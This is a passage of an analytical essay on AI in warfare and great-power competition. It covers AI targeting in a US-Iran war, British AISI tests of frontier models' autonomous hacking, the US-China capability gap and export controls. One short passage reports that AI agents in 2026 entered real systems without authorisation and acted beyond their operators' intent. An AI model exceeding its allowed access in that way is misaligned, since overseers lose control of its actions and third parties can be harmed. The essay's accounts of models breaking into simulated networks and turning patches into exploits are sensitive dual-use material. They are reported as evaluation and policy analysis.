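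Supporters of military AI have hoped that it would reduce civilian deaths. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined its early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had. He says in the title that civilian harm increased, but an increase alone doesn't show that AI was responsible, because American strikes in Somalia also became much more frequent in those years.

Wattan News Agency's *هكذا خذل الذكاء الاصطناعي حرب ترمب على إيران*, an Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, relays a September CNN report that intelligence produced with AI led American officials to believe, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. They discovered the mistake only after moving forces to compel an inspection, and one source said the incident had nearly started a war. The summary also quotes Joseph Chapa, an ethicist at the University of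 Massachusetts Boston, who says that armed forces use AI systems to decide faster, but people have to slow down to check the results. Better software will not entirely remove this difficulty.

The Pentagon began its full investigation of the Minab school strike in March, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review. In July, members of Congress pressed the Pentagon to release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school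 strike past November midterms*. The report was still unpublished on 26 November, and draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would force its release.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission reached the same finding about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people, and that the mission's report is not binding.

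### Nine months of war

Cooper said the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region and American interests. But almost any heavy bombing will degrade an enemy to some extent, and Trump had set much larger aims. According to Sullivan (2026), in *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, they ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon. In June, Turse (2026) argued in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of them. Turse writes for The Intercept, a news site very critical of the war.

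Neither an April ceasefire nor a preliminary peace deal in June ended the conflict, and fighting resumed on 8 July. For about two weeks, American forces bombed Iran's southern coast and the area around the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. Cooper then recommended stopping the bombing.

Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), based on an Axios report, shows that when Cooper described the list of designated targets in Iran as "mostly exhausted", he meant only the targets for the two-week campaign. O'Connor's less complete account makes the phrase sound as if it covered the whole country. About 20 per cent of the targets from Operation Epic Fury, the first phase of the war, remained, or roughly 3,000 if the 13,000 already hit were the other 80 per cent. Cooper argued that limited strikes were no longer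 useful and that Trump should either return to full-scale war or stop. Trump paused the bombing on 24 July.

By then the war had also hurt the United States. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that a shortage of air-defence interceptors could make it harder to protect American troops and allies. ANI's *US top military commander recommended stopping bombing campaign around Strait of Hormuz*, citing CNN, puts American losses since February at 18 dead and 624 wounded. In late August, AP's *After six months of war in Iran* (2026) reported that there was no clear way out of the war, despite Trump's repeated claims of victory.

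Cooper had told officials in July that the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, but any reduction didn't last. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) cites a British maritime centre that recorded 53 attacks in and around the strait from March to September, or about eight a month, then 31 in October and about 19 in the first 18 days of November. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the Republicans' defeats in the November elections.

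Estimates of how far Iran has closed the strait vary with the measure used. International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports 5.4 visible crossings a day at the end of November, down from 84.8 before the crisis. That is 6 per cent of normal, but the count leaves out ships that switch off their tracking signals. The shipping-data firm Kpler counted 147 crossings in a week in late November, or 21 a day, according to International Business Times Australia's *Strait Of Hormuz Latest*. Eleven tankers a day were crossing, down from 50 before the war.

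Central Command says more than 4,000 commercial ships have crossed the strait under American protection in recent months, with cargo that included 2 billion barrels of crude oil. Before the war, the strait carried about that much oil in 100 days. Iran has therefore not stopped the oil trade, but it has kept traffic far below normal despite opposition from the world's strongest navy. On 10 November, Iran declared that it would not reopen the strait until the United States met its conditions.

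### Why the pace did not decide the war

Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has claimed that a system that cuts the kill chain from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. The war with Iran is strong evidence against that claim, but it doesn't show that AI failed. Despite the title of O'Connor's article, the former officials he cites mostly think the systems worked as designed.

Part of the trouble was that commanders measured success by the number of targets hit. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Like the American count of trucks destroyed in Laos, the number of targets hit measures what the attacker has done, not how much the enemy can still do or whether he is closer to giving in. Maven may make this mistake more tempting because it lets a headquarters raise the number so quickly.

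The aims were also unclear, and some may have been unachievable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, relays a diplomat's assessment in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*. The diplomat, from an uninvolved country, thought the United States had underestimated Iran's resilience, overestimated the chance of overthrowing its government and failed to foresee its countermoves. Marcus adds that language models are bad at strategy because they perform poorly in new situations and flatter their users, but he presumes, without offering evidence, that the government used AI to plan its strategy. One of his readers reported asking the Chinese model DeepSeek, just before the war, whether Trump could replace the Iranian government with one he found tolerable. DeepSeek answered that the odds were practically zero. The anecdote proves little,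 though the model's forecast may have been less optimistic than that of the people who ordered the attack.

These failures of judgement fit Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that good data and clear goals become more important as prediction gets easier. The United States could process intelligence faster than any opponent, but it had an outdated record for the school in Minab and no agreed definition of victory.

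Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, sees the Iran war as another failure of strategic bombing, which AI did nothing to prevent. Bombing can destroy buildings and kill leaders, but it can't occupy a country or determine who governs it next. Khamenei's son succeeded him, and the state kept fighting. Air power has sometimes worked, though. In 1999 NATO forced Serbia to withdraw its troops from Kosovo after 78 days of bombing, without an invasion. But NATO was asking Serbia to give up a province, and a government that fears for its own survival has much less reason to yield.

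Iran also changed its methods after the bombing damaged its conventional forces, relying on drones, mines and other attacks on merchant ships. The Americans responded by helping small tankers to cross with their tracking signals off and transfer their oil to larger ships on the other side. Iran then attacked the ships on that route and added the tugboats used in the transfers to its list of targets. Sina Toossi of the Center for International Policy told ABC News that this was "a cycle of adaptation and counter-adaptation".

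Iran needs far fewer successes in this contest than the United States does. The British and Kpler figures together give a rate of roughly one attack for every 25 crossings in the first part of November, though a few of the ships attacked may not have been crossing. At that rate, a ship that makes ten crossings has about a one-in-three chance of being attacked. To bring that risk below 5 per cent, the Americans would have to cut the rate to about one attack in 200 crossings by preventing seven of every eight attacks. Better AI might help them find drones and small boats before they strike, but the Iranians can launch these weapons from anywhere along a long coastline, and strikes on 13,000 targets have not stopped them.

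## AI hacking capability and how long a lead lasts

Outsiders know much more about how well frontier models can hack than about how much Maven contributed to the bombing of Iran, which they can only infer. This is because the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023 and publishes many of its results. Pruet and colleagues cite hacking as an example of "spiky AI", meaning AI with extraordinary ability in a narrow area. A short lead also seems most likely to matter in hacking, since cyber weapons can be made without a factory.

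### A simulated attack in 32 steps

One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to take it over completely, which requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' tasks.

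In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. These samples are too small to rank the models reliably, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. But Epoch AI combined about fifteen other cyber benchmarks and also found that Mythos Preview was a major advance.

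Long attacks magnify small differences in skill. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in a row and has the same independent chance of success at each. If that chance is 90 per cent, the model finishes only 3 per cent of the time (0.9³²). At 96.3 per cent it finishes 30 per cent of the time, and at 98.4 per cent, 60 per cent of the time. Real steps are not independent, but the example shows how the ability to break into a particular network could appear suddenly even if skill at each step improved gradually.

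The Last Ones is easier than a real attack on a well-protected company because its network has no active defenders and lacks common security tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

AISI also tracks, in human working time, the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. AISI could not say how much better, because Mythos Preview completed even the longest tasks in the set every time.

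### Zero Energy

In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking. The rating means the model can develop and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets by itself, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). AISI found independent support for the rating when it tested the model on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to develop. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security and no deliberate weakness. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and did not find a complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

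AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

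AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed, dates from July, and GPT-6 Astra, which always succeeded, came about two months later, in September. By mid-November, Astra's successor could do the same work in roughly a third of the time.

The test still favoured the models in several ways. A configuration mistake that AISI had missed made some protected systems easier to reach. Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also disabled OpenAI's safeguards, but this matters little for a contest between states, because a government with its own copy of a model could do the same.

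The simulation again had no team of human defenders, which was its most important omission. A run that takes 15 hours gives a good team time to notice the intruder and shut it out. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade such a team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations without human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

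### How far behind the Chinese models are

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and anyone can test them, so they provide the best public measure of how far China lags. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched two of them with earlier closed American models that had similar scores, then counted the months between their releases.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about five months behind on short tasks but did worse on The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks. AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. It warned that Chinese developers might not match the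 more recent jump in capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026. In October, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the lag had not necessarily grown since July.

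A single benchmark can make the lag look much smaller. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws. But its developer, Z.ai, had trained it to find flaws, and it trailed both American models at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also well behind the American leaders in offensive tasks.

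If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a leader that is L months ahead can complete tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long. With a lead of four to seven months, it can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. If the doubling time were eight months, the same lead would allow tasks only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long.

These figures compare published models, which may differ from what governments have. An American agency might use a model months before its release, and China might be keeping a better one secret. Haigh expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach the ability shown on Zero Energy, which would be about 4 to 16 months after GPT-6 Astra appeared.

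### What shortens or lengthens a lead

A follower can catch up faster than the leader advanced because it doesn't have to repeat every failed experiment. It can learn from published research which methods work. It can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. The Decoder suggests that distillation may partly explain Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. That would make sense if the American models it learned from had refused most hacking requests, leaving it few examples to copy. Theft could end a lead much more abruptly, because a thief who copied a model's parameters would get all its abilities at once. The thief would still need the chips to run it.

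Compute helps the leader stay ahead. Pruet and colleagues note that the developers who first reached important thresholds were those investing in enormous computing resources. In AISI's tests, finished models' results also kept improving with extra compute, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the words and parts of words a model processes).

But cheap models partly offset this advantage. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If DeepSeek V4-Pro had only a 3 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each run, an attacker could try 71 times for $85 and would have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent. However, an alert defender would notice many of the failures. Extra attempts also don't help when a model can't do the task at all, as seems to have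 been the case for GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy.

Developers can also lengthen the lead by restricting who uses their models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. This makes distillation harder and gives selected defenders a head start. Z.ai only delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks while it tested the model with security partners. Once a model's parameters are published, no laboratory can enforce safeguards on downloaded copies, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out.

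Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, doubts that restricting the release of AI models can keep their hacking abilities away from attackers. He thinks the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have reached the same conclusion. They are probably right in the long run, but even a few months' delay may be useful.

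### What a state could do with six months

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had early access to Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists the company's improved techniques for using the models as one of the two main reasons for the increase, so access to the model was not enough by itself.

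Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". Whether they do depends on how quickly people install the fixes. Suppose a state gets a new model six months before its rival, the model immediately finds 423 flaws in software that both countries use, and the state reports them all. Suppose also that once a fix is released, the share of machines without it halves every h months, so that after t months it is 2^(−t/h).

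The table shows the average share of the 423 flaws still unpatched on a machine when the rival gets the same model. The faster developer sends out all its fixes after one month. The slower one sends out 30 at the end of each month, which is about Mozilla's old pace.

| Developer's pace | Time for half the machines to install a fix | Flaws still open after six months |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | 1 month | 3% |
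| All in one month | 6 months | 56% |
| 30 a month | 1 month | 71% |
| 30 a month | 6 months | 90% |

The same model and the same lead could leave the state almost safe from these flaws or hardly safer than before. A lead in AI therefore protects a country from them only if its software companies, hospitals and power stations can fix them quickly enough.

The state could instead keep the flaws secret and stockpile them for attacks. Its rival would find them when it got the model in month six and could have all the fixes ready by month seven. If half of the rival's remaining unfixed machines installed the fixes each month, fewer than 2 per cent would still be vulnerable by month 13. If it took six months for half of them to install the fixes, half would still be vulnerable by then, so the stockpile would remain useful long after the lead had ended. But keeping the flaws secret would also leave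 the state's own computers exposed. A state whose own organisations update slowly would run a large risk, because the rival could use the same flaws against it from month six.

Publishing a fix is also risky, because a model can often work out the flaw from it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview produced 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, and 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. According to The Decoder, Anthropic concluded that one person could turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. Epoch AI got similar results with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. For six Firefox releases, the model produced working exploits, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

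A rival can therefore use a weaker model to attack machines that have not installed the leader's published fixes, instead of waiting six months for the leader's model. This is one reason the NCSC wants organisations to deal with flaws in exposed systems within hours instead of days. Many will struggle. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports the NCSC's warning that energy and other critical sectors still rely on old systems never designed to connect to the internet.

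### Does hacking bring lasting power?

Even a state that could break into most of its rival's networks might find it hard to make the rival obey. Many scholars of cyber conflict have concluded that hacking is a poor tool of coercion. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that the damage from hacking is mostly temporary, so it can rarely change the balance of power unless military force follows. A threat to hack is also hard to make convincing without revealing the method of attack, which would give the rival a chance to fix the weakness.

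Past attacks mostly fit his argument. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and later expanded its programme. In December 2015, Russian hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but Ukraine did not change its policy towards Russia.

Another school of thought holds that coercion is the wrong test of hacking's value. Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that states use hacking to gain advantages directly, through continuous intrusions that each fall short of war. A state that steals weapons designs for years may gain power without threatening anyone. Similarly, a state with a temporary lead in hacking might prolong it by stealing a rival's AI research or sabotaging the rival's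 training runs.

AI also weakens part of Gartzke's argument. If a state has only one way into a rival's power grid, using it probably means losing it. If a model can find another for a few hundred dollars, the state can demonstrate its ability and still have a threat left. It might also attack again after each repair, making the damage less temporary. However, keeping the power off takes more than getting into a network, and the rival could retaliate with missiles instead of a cyberattack. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) considers AI unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make those actors faster and more efficient.

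There are signs that AI-assisted attacks are already growing in scale. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports a major AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. According to the same article, the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Better detection or more willingness to report may explain part of the rise, and a count of attacks does not show whether any state gained leverage over Britain.

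Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that when hackers improve an operation's speed, the intensity of its effects or their control over those effects, they usually do worse on another of the three. AI helps with speed, but it may make control harder. In 2026 some laboratories' agents entered real systems without authorisation, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes several incidents across the sector in which agents did things their operators had not intended.

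An AI agent that exceeds its orders is much less useful to a military, however skilled it is. It might reveal an intrusion that took years to prepare, or damage a neutral country's hospitals. Even if it did so in only one operation in 1,000, a state that ran 5,000 operations a year should expect about five such incidents. Human hackers can lose control too. In 2017 NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. But an agent may take thousands of actions before anyone reviews them. A government might accept that risk in open war. It would be far more dangerous in a nuclear crisis, because a rival that found the agent in its missile-warning network could not know that it was there without orders.

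## The United States and China: invention, production and adoption

In hacking, the best Chinese open-weight models trail the leading American models by about half a year. The value of that lead depends partly on how each country uses the AI it already has. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding, writing about whole economies, and Michael Horowitz, writing about armed forces, have argued that the inventor of a technology often gains less from it than whoever learns to use it well.

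### Ding on the rise of great powers

Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, usually decades after their invention, and go to the country that spreads them through the most industries. In his account, spreading them depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers who can install, adapt and repair the new machines than on brilliant inventors. Many historians and economists have instead thought that a country rises by dominating the newest and fastest-growing industries.

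Ding tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. In the first, he gives more credit to the spread of iron machinery through many trades than to cotton, Britain's most spectacular industry. France's scientists were at least as good as Britain's, but Britain had more mechanics.

In the decades before 1914, Germany led the world in chemistry and made the great majority of its synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms used to make guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. He also credits American colleges, which trained mechanical engineers in large numbers.

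Japan is the most useful case because it led in new industries but did not rise as expected. By the late 1980s Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors and dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. It never did, Ding argues, because American businesses used computers across far more of the economy, helped by universities that had expanded computer science early.

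Three cases are too few to rule out other explanations. The United States of 1900 also had more people, land and coal than its rivals, and Japan's growth suffered from a financial crash in the early 1990s. Productivity also differs from military power. The Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear weapons with a much smaller and less efficient economy. *Engines of Power* (2023), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, tries to connect the two. It argues that electricity slowly changed armed forces as a whole, through communications, gunnery and the factories that supplied them, and that it most helped countries with a broad industrial base.

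Ding has also applied the theory to China. Using indicators from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, he found that China ranked, on average, about 14th in the world for its capacity to innovate but only about 47th for its capacity to spread innovations. If that is still true, China could build models as good as American ones and still gain less from them than the United States gains from its own.

### Horowitz and the aircraft carrier

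Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that which armed forces gain from a major innovation depends on their adoption capacity, meaning whether they can afford the innovation and reorganise to use it. Affording it is easier if civilian industry already makes the equipment cheaply. Horowitz expects reorganising to be easier for armed forces that spend on experiments, define their main task broadly and are young enough to have few internal groups that can block change. Innovations that need only money tend to favour rich states, which are usually already strong, but those that need deep reorganisation can upset the balance of power because a rich state may be unable to adopt them.

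Britain invented the modern aircraft carrier. HMS Argus, which entered service in September 1918, was the first with a full-length flight deck. But in the same year Britain merged its naval air service into the new Royal Air Force, and the navy did not fully regain control of its aircraft until 1939. British admirals mostly expected carrier aircraft to support the battleships by finding the enemy fleet and slowing it down.

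The American navy started later but experimented more. War games at the Naval War College in the 1920s suggested that aircraft did far more damage in one large attack than in several small ones. Captain Joseph Reeves then found faster ways to park, launch and recover aircraft on the Langley, a coal ship converted into a carrier, and raised the number it operated from about 14 to more than 40. In a 1929 exercise, the carrier Saratoga broke away from the battle fleet and made a surprise mock attack on the Panama Canal. Carriers had begun to replace the battleship, and officers could now make a career in carrier aviation.

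Britain led in inventing the aircraft carrier. Japan and the United States led in adopting it, and both used it well, but production also helped decide the war in the Pacific. American shipyards commissioned 17 large carriers of the Essex class before the war ended. Neither Britain nor Japan could match that scale of production, and Japan could not have crewed nearly that many carriers.

Other countries could see from 1942 how carriers worked, but few have operated them well. The Soviet Union put most of its effort into submarines and missiles that could sink carriers. China commissioned its first carrier in 2012, 94 years after Argus, using a hull it bought from Ukraine. Horowitz's theory fits this history, but so do simpler explanations. The Soviet Union was a land power that hardly needed carriers, and Britain was short of money after 1945. Some of Britain's earlier choices were also reasonable.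 Its carriers of 1940 held less than half as many aircraft as American ones partly because they had armoured decks, which helped them survive bombing in the Mediterranean.

### When the inventor would still win

Both theories conflict with the dominance doctrine, because a follower that adopts AI more widely may gain more from it than the leader. Suppose the leader's AI makes organisations that fully adopt it 50 per cent more productive, and the follower's older AI makes them 40 per cent more productive. If organisations producing a fifth of the leader's output adopt its AI, the leader's economy gains 10 per cent. If organisations producing two-fifths of the follower's output adopt the older AI, the follower's economy gains 16 per cent. To match that without wider adoption, the leader would need AI that made organisations 80 per cent more productive.

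Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would answer that AI will drive its own adoption. People had to rebuild factories to use electricity, whereas a good enough model could write the software that connects it to a company's records and then train the staff. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that generative AI reached 53 per cent adoption in three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But a business can use a chatbot without reorganising around it, and the report also found that the share of organisations using AI agents was still in single digits for nearly every business function.

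A better reply is that the most dangerous uses of AI require few people. A laboratory that designs a new sensor, or a unit that breaks into a rival's missile-warning network, might employ a few thousand. The country would have the weapon even if the rest of its economy did not use AI. Ding's theory explains little about that case, although Horowitz's still applies once the armed forces have to build the weapon in quantity and reorganise around it.

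### The two countries in figures

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Score of best model on Arena, March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 |
| Notable AI models released, 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Share of world's GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | About 4,400 TWh | About 10,000 TWh |
| Share of new industrial robots, 2024 | About 6% | 54% |
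| Science and engineering graduates, 2020 | 0.8 million | 3.6 million |

The model scores come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. The American lead of 39 points means that users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. Stanford HAI describes the lead as 2.7 per cent and says the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed". The 2.7 per cent figure means very little, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If every model's score were 1,000 points lower, the same 39-point lead would be 8.4 per cent.

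The ratings also reflect how pleasant a model is to talk to more than its ability in weapons science. The Stanford report cites research suggesting that developers can raise a model's rating by adapting it to the site. The gap also changes over time, and was only 5 points in February 2025. The American lead is clearer in the tests of hacking.

The United States has a much larger lead in compute. *The AI Balance of Power*, by Segal, puts that lead at five to one, based on data that cover only a fraction of the world's clusters of GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a country with one-fifth of its rival's compute needs about 16 months to reach the level its rival has today. China's models are less than 16 months behind on most tests, which suggests that its developers get more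 out of each chip, copy more, or use chips outside China. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers.

The private investment figures exaggerate the American lead because they leave out government funding. Stanford HAI estimates that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Even if all of it had come in the last ten years of that period, it would average $18.4 billion a year. Adding this to China's private total would still leave the United States ahead by about nine to one, down from 23 to one.

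China leads in most of what a country needs to make physical weapons. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) lists energy infrastructure among China's advantages. It installs more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. The Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's commercial drones, and both armies in Ukraine rely on Chinese parts. China's largest shipbuilder launched more commercial tonnage in 2024 than the whole American shipbuilding industry had built since the Second World War, according to a 2025 CSIS study.

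A yard that builds cargo ships cannot build destroyers at the same rate, because a warship is mostly sensors, weapons and wiring. But it has the docks, cranes and steelworkers to repair them. In a long war, this repair capacity might matter more than the quality of the first fleet, as it did in the Pacific after 1942. RAND's hypothetical battle between jets and drones also suggests that numbers can matter more than quality, if the cheaper aircraft can reach the fight together.

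China also trains more engineers, the group that matters most in Ding's theory. The graduate figures in the table come from a CSET comparison, and the two countries define the fields and degrees somewhat differently. The United States has made up for its smaller numbers by attracting foreigners. Segal reports that China trains nearly half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. But according to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. These figures imply a fall of only about 45 per cent before the last year. The sudden drop may be partly due to recent moves that are not yet in the data.

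The evidence on adoption is poor. Stanford HAI ranks the United States only 24th for use of generative AI, at 28.3 per cent of people. Its report also gives a figure of 53 per cent for adoption in general, which must be a different measure. Among organisations, adoption increased most in China and Europe in 2025. China's use of robots suggests that its factories adopt new machinery quickly, regardless of the 2020 rankings, but a country can be good at installing robots and bad at getting hospitals or small firms to use software.

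### Export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to extend its lead by restricting China's access to the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. The controls work because the supply chain depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. China's chipmakers have to use older machines, which take more steps to print the same circuit and waste more chips.

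The controls cannot stop China from building good models, but they can delay it. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, cutting a country's compute in half sets it back about seven months, and cutting it to a tenth sets it back almost two years. Better algorithms can make up some of the difference. If they reduce the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a developer can offset the loss of half its compute in about eight months, though its rival's algorithms will be improving too.

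There is some evidence that the controls hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His engineers nevertheless trained the model behind the company's January 2025 breakthrough on Nvidia chips designed to stay just within the first version of the rules. Nobody can say how much of the present gap the controls explain, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them.

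By late 2026 the United States allowed licensed sales to China of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, but on 16 November it moved to stop Chinese companies from using better chips in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies with headquarters in the United States. Days later Trump suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

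China has ordered few H200s. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China was trying to build its own chips but was "probably many years behind". Bessent has an interest in saying that the policy works. Low orders could mean that Chinese companies have enough domestic or rented chips, or that Beijing would rather accept worse models for a while than depend on an American supplier. If Beijing is making that choice, the controls may help the United States for a few years but lead to a stronger competitor later.

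China can also retaliate. It refines most of the world's gallium and germanium, which are used in radars and infrared sensors. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China's suspension of a ban on exporting these metals to the United States was due to expire in late November, and its commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule.

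Controls on the best chips have little effect on the cheapest weapons, such as drones. The computers that steer drones into their targets need only modest chips, which China can make itself, so its advantage in making drones is unaffected. The controls mainly affect frontier models and whatever those models contribute to weapons research, hacking and planning.

### The Pentagon's rollout

Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, which called for an "AI-first" force, was largely about adoption. It set up seven leading projects, including one for drone swarms and another for AI agents that help plan campaigns. Hegseth told officials to make the newest commercial models available to staff within 30 days of public release. He also wanted contracts to permit any lawful use, the demand at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic.

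Some of this happened quickly. The GenAI.mil service opened in December 2025 to offer commercial models to the department's roughly three million staff, and Maven was already in wide use before the war with Iran. In September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The command has only been announced so far, but a separate command with its own budget and promotions is the kind of change that matters in Horowitz's theory, since carrier aviation grew once officers could build careers in it.

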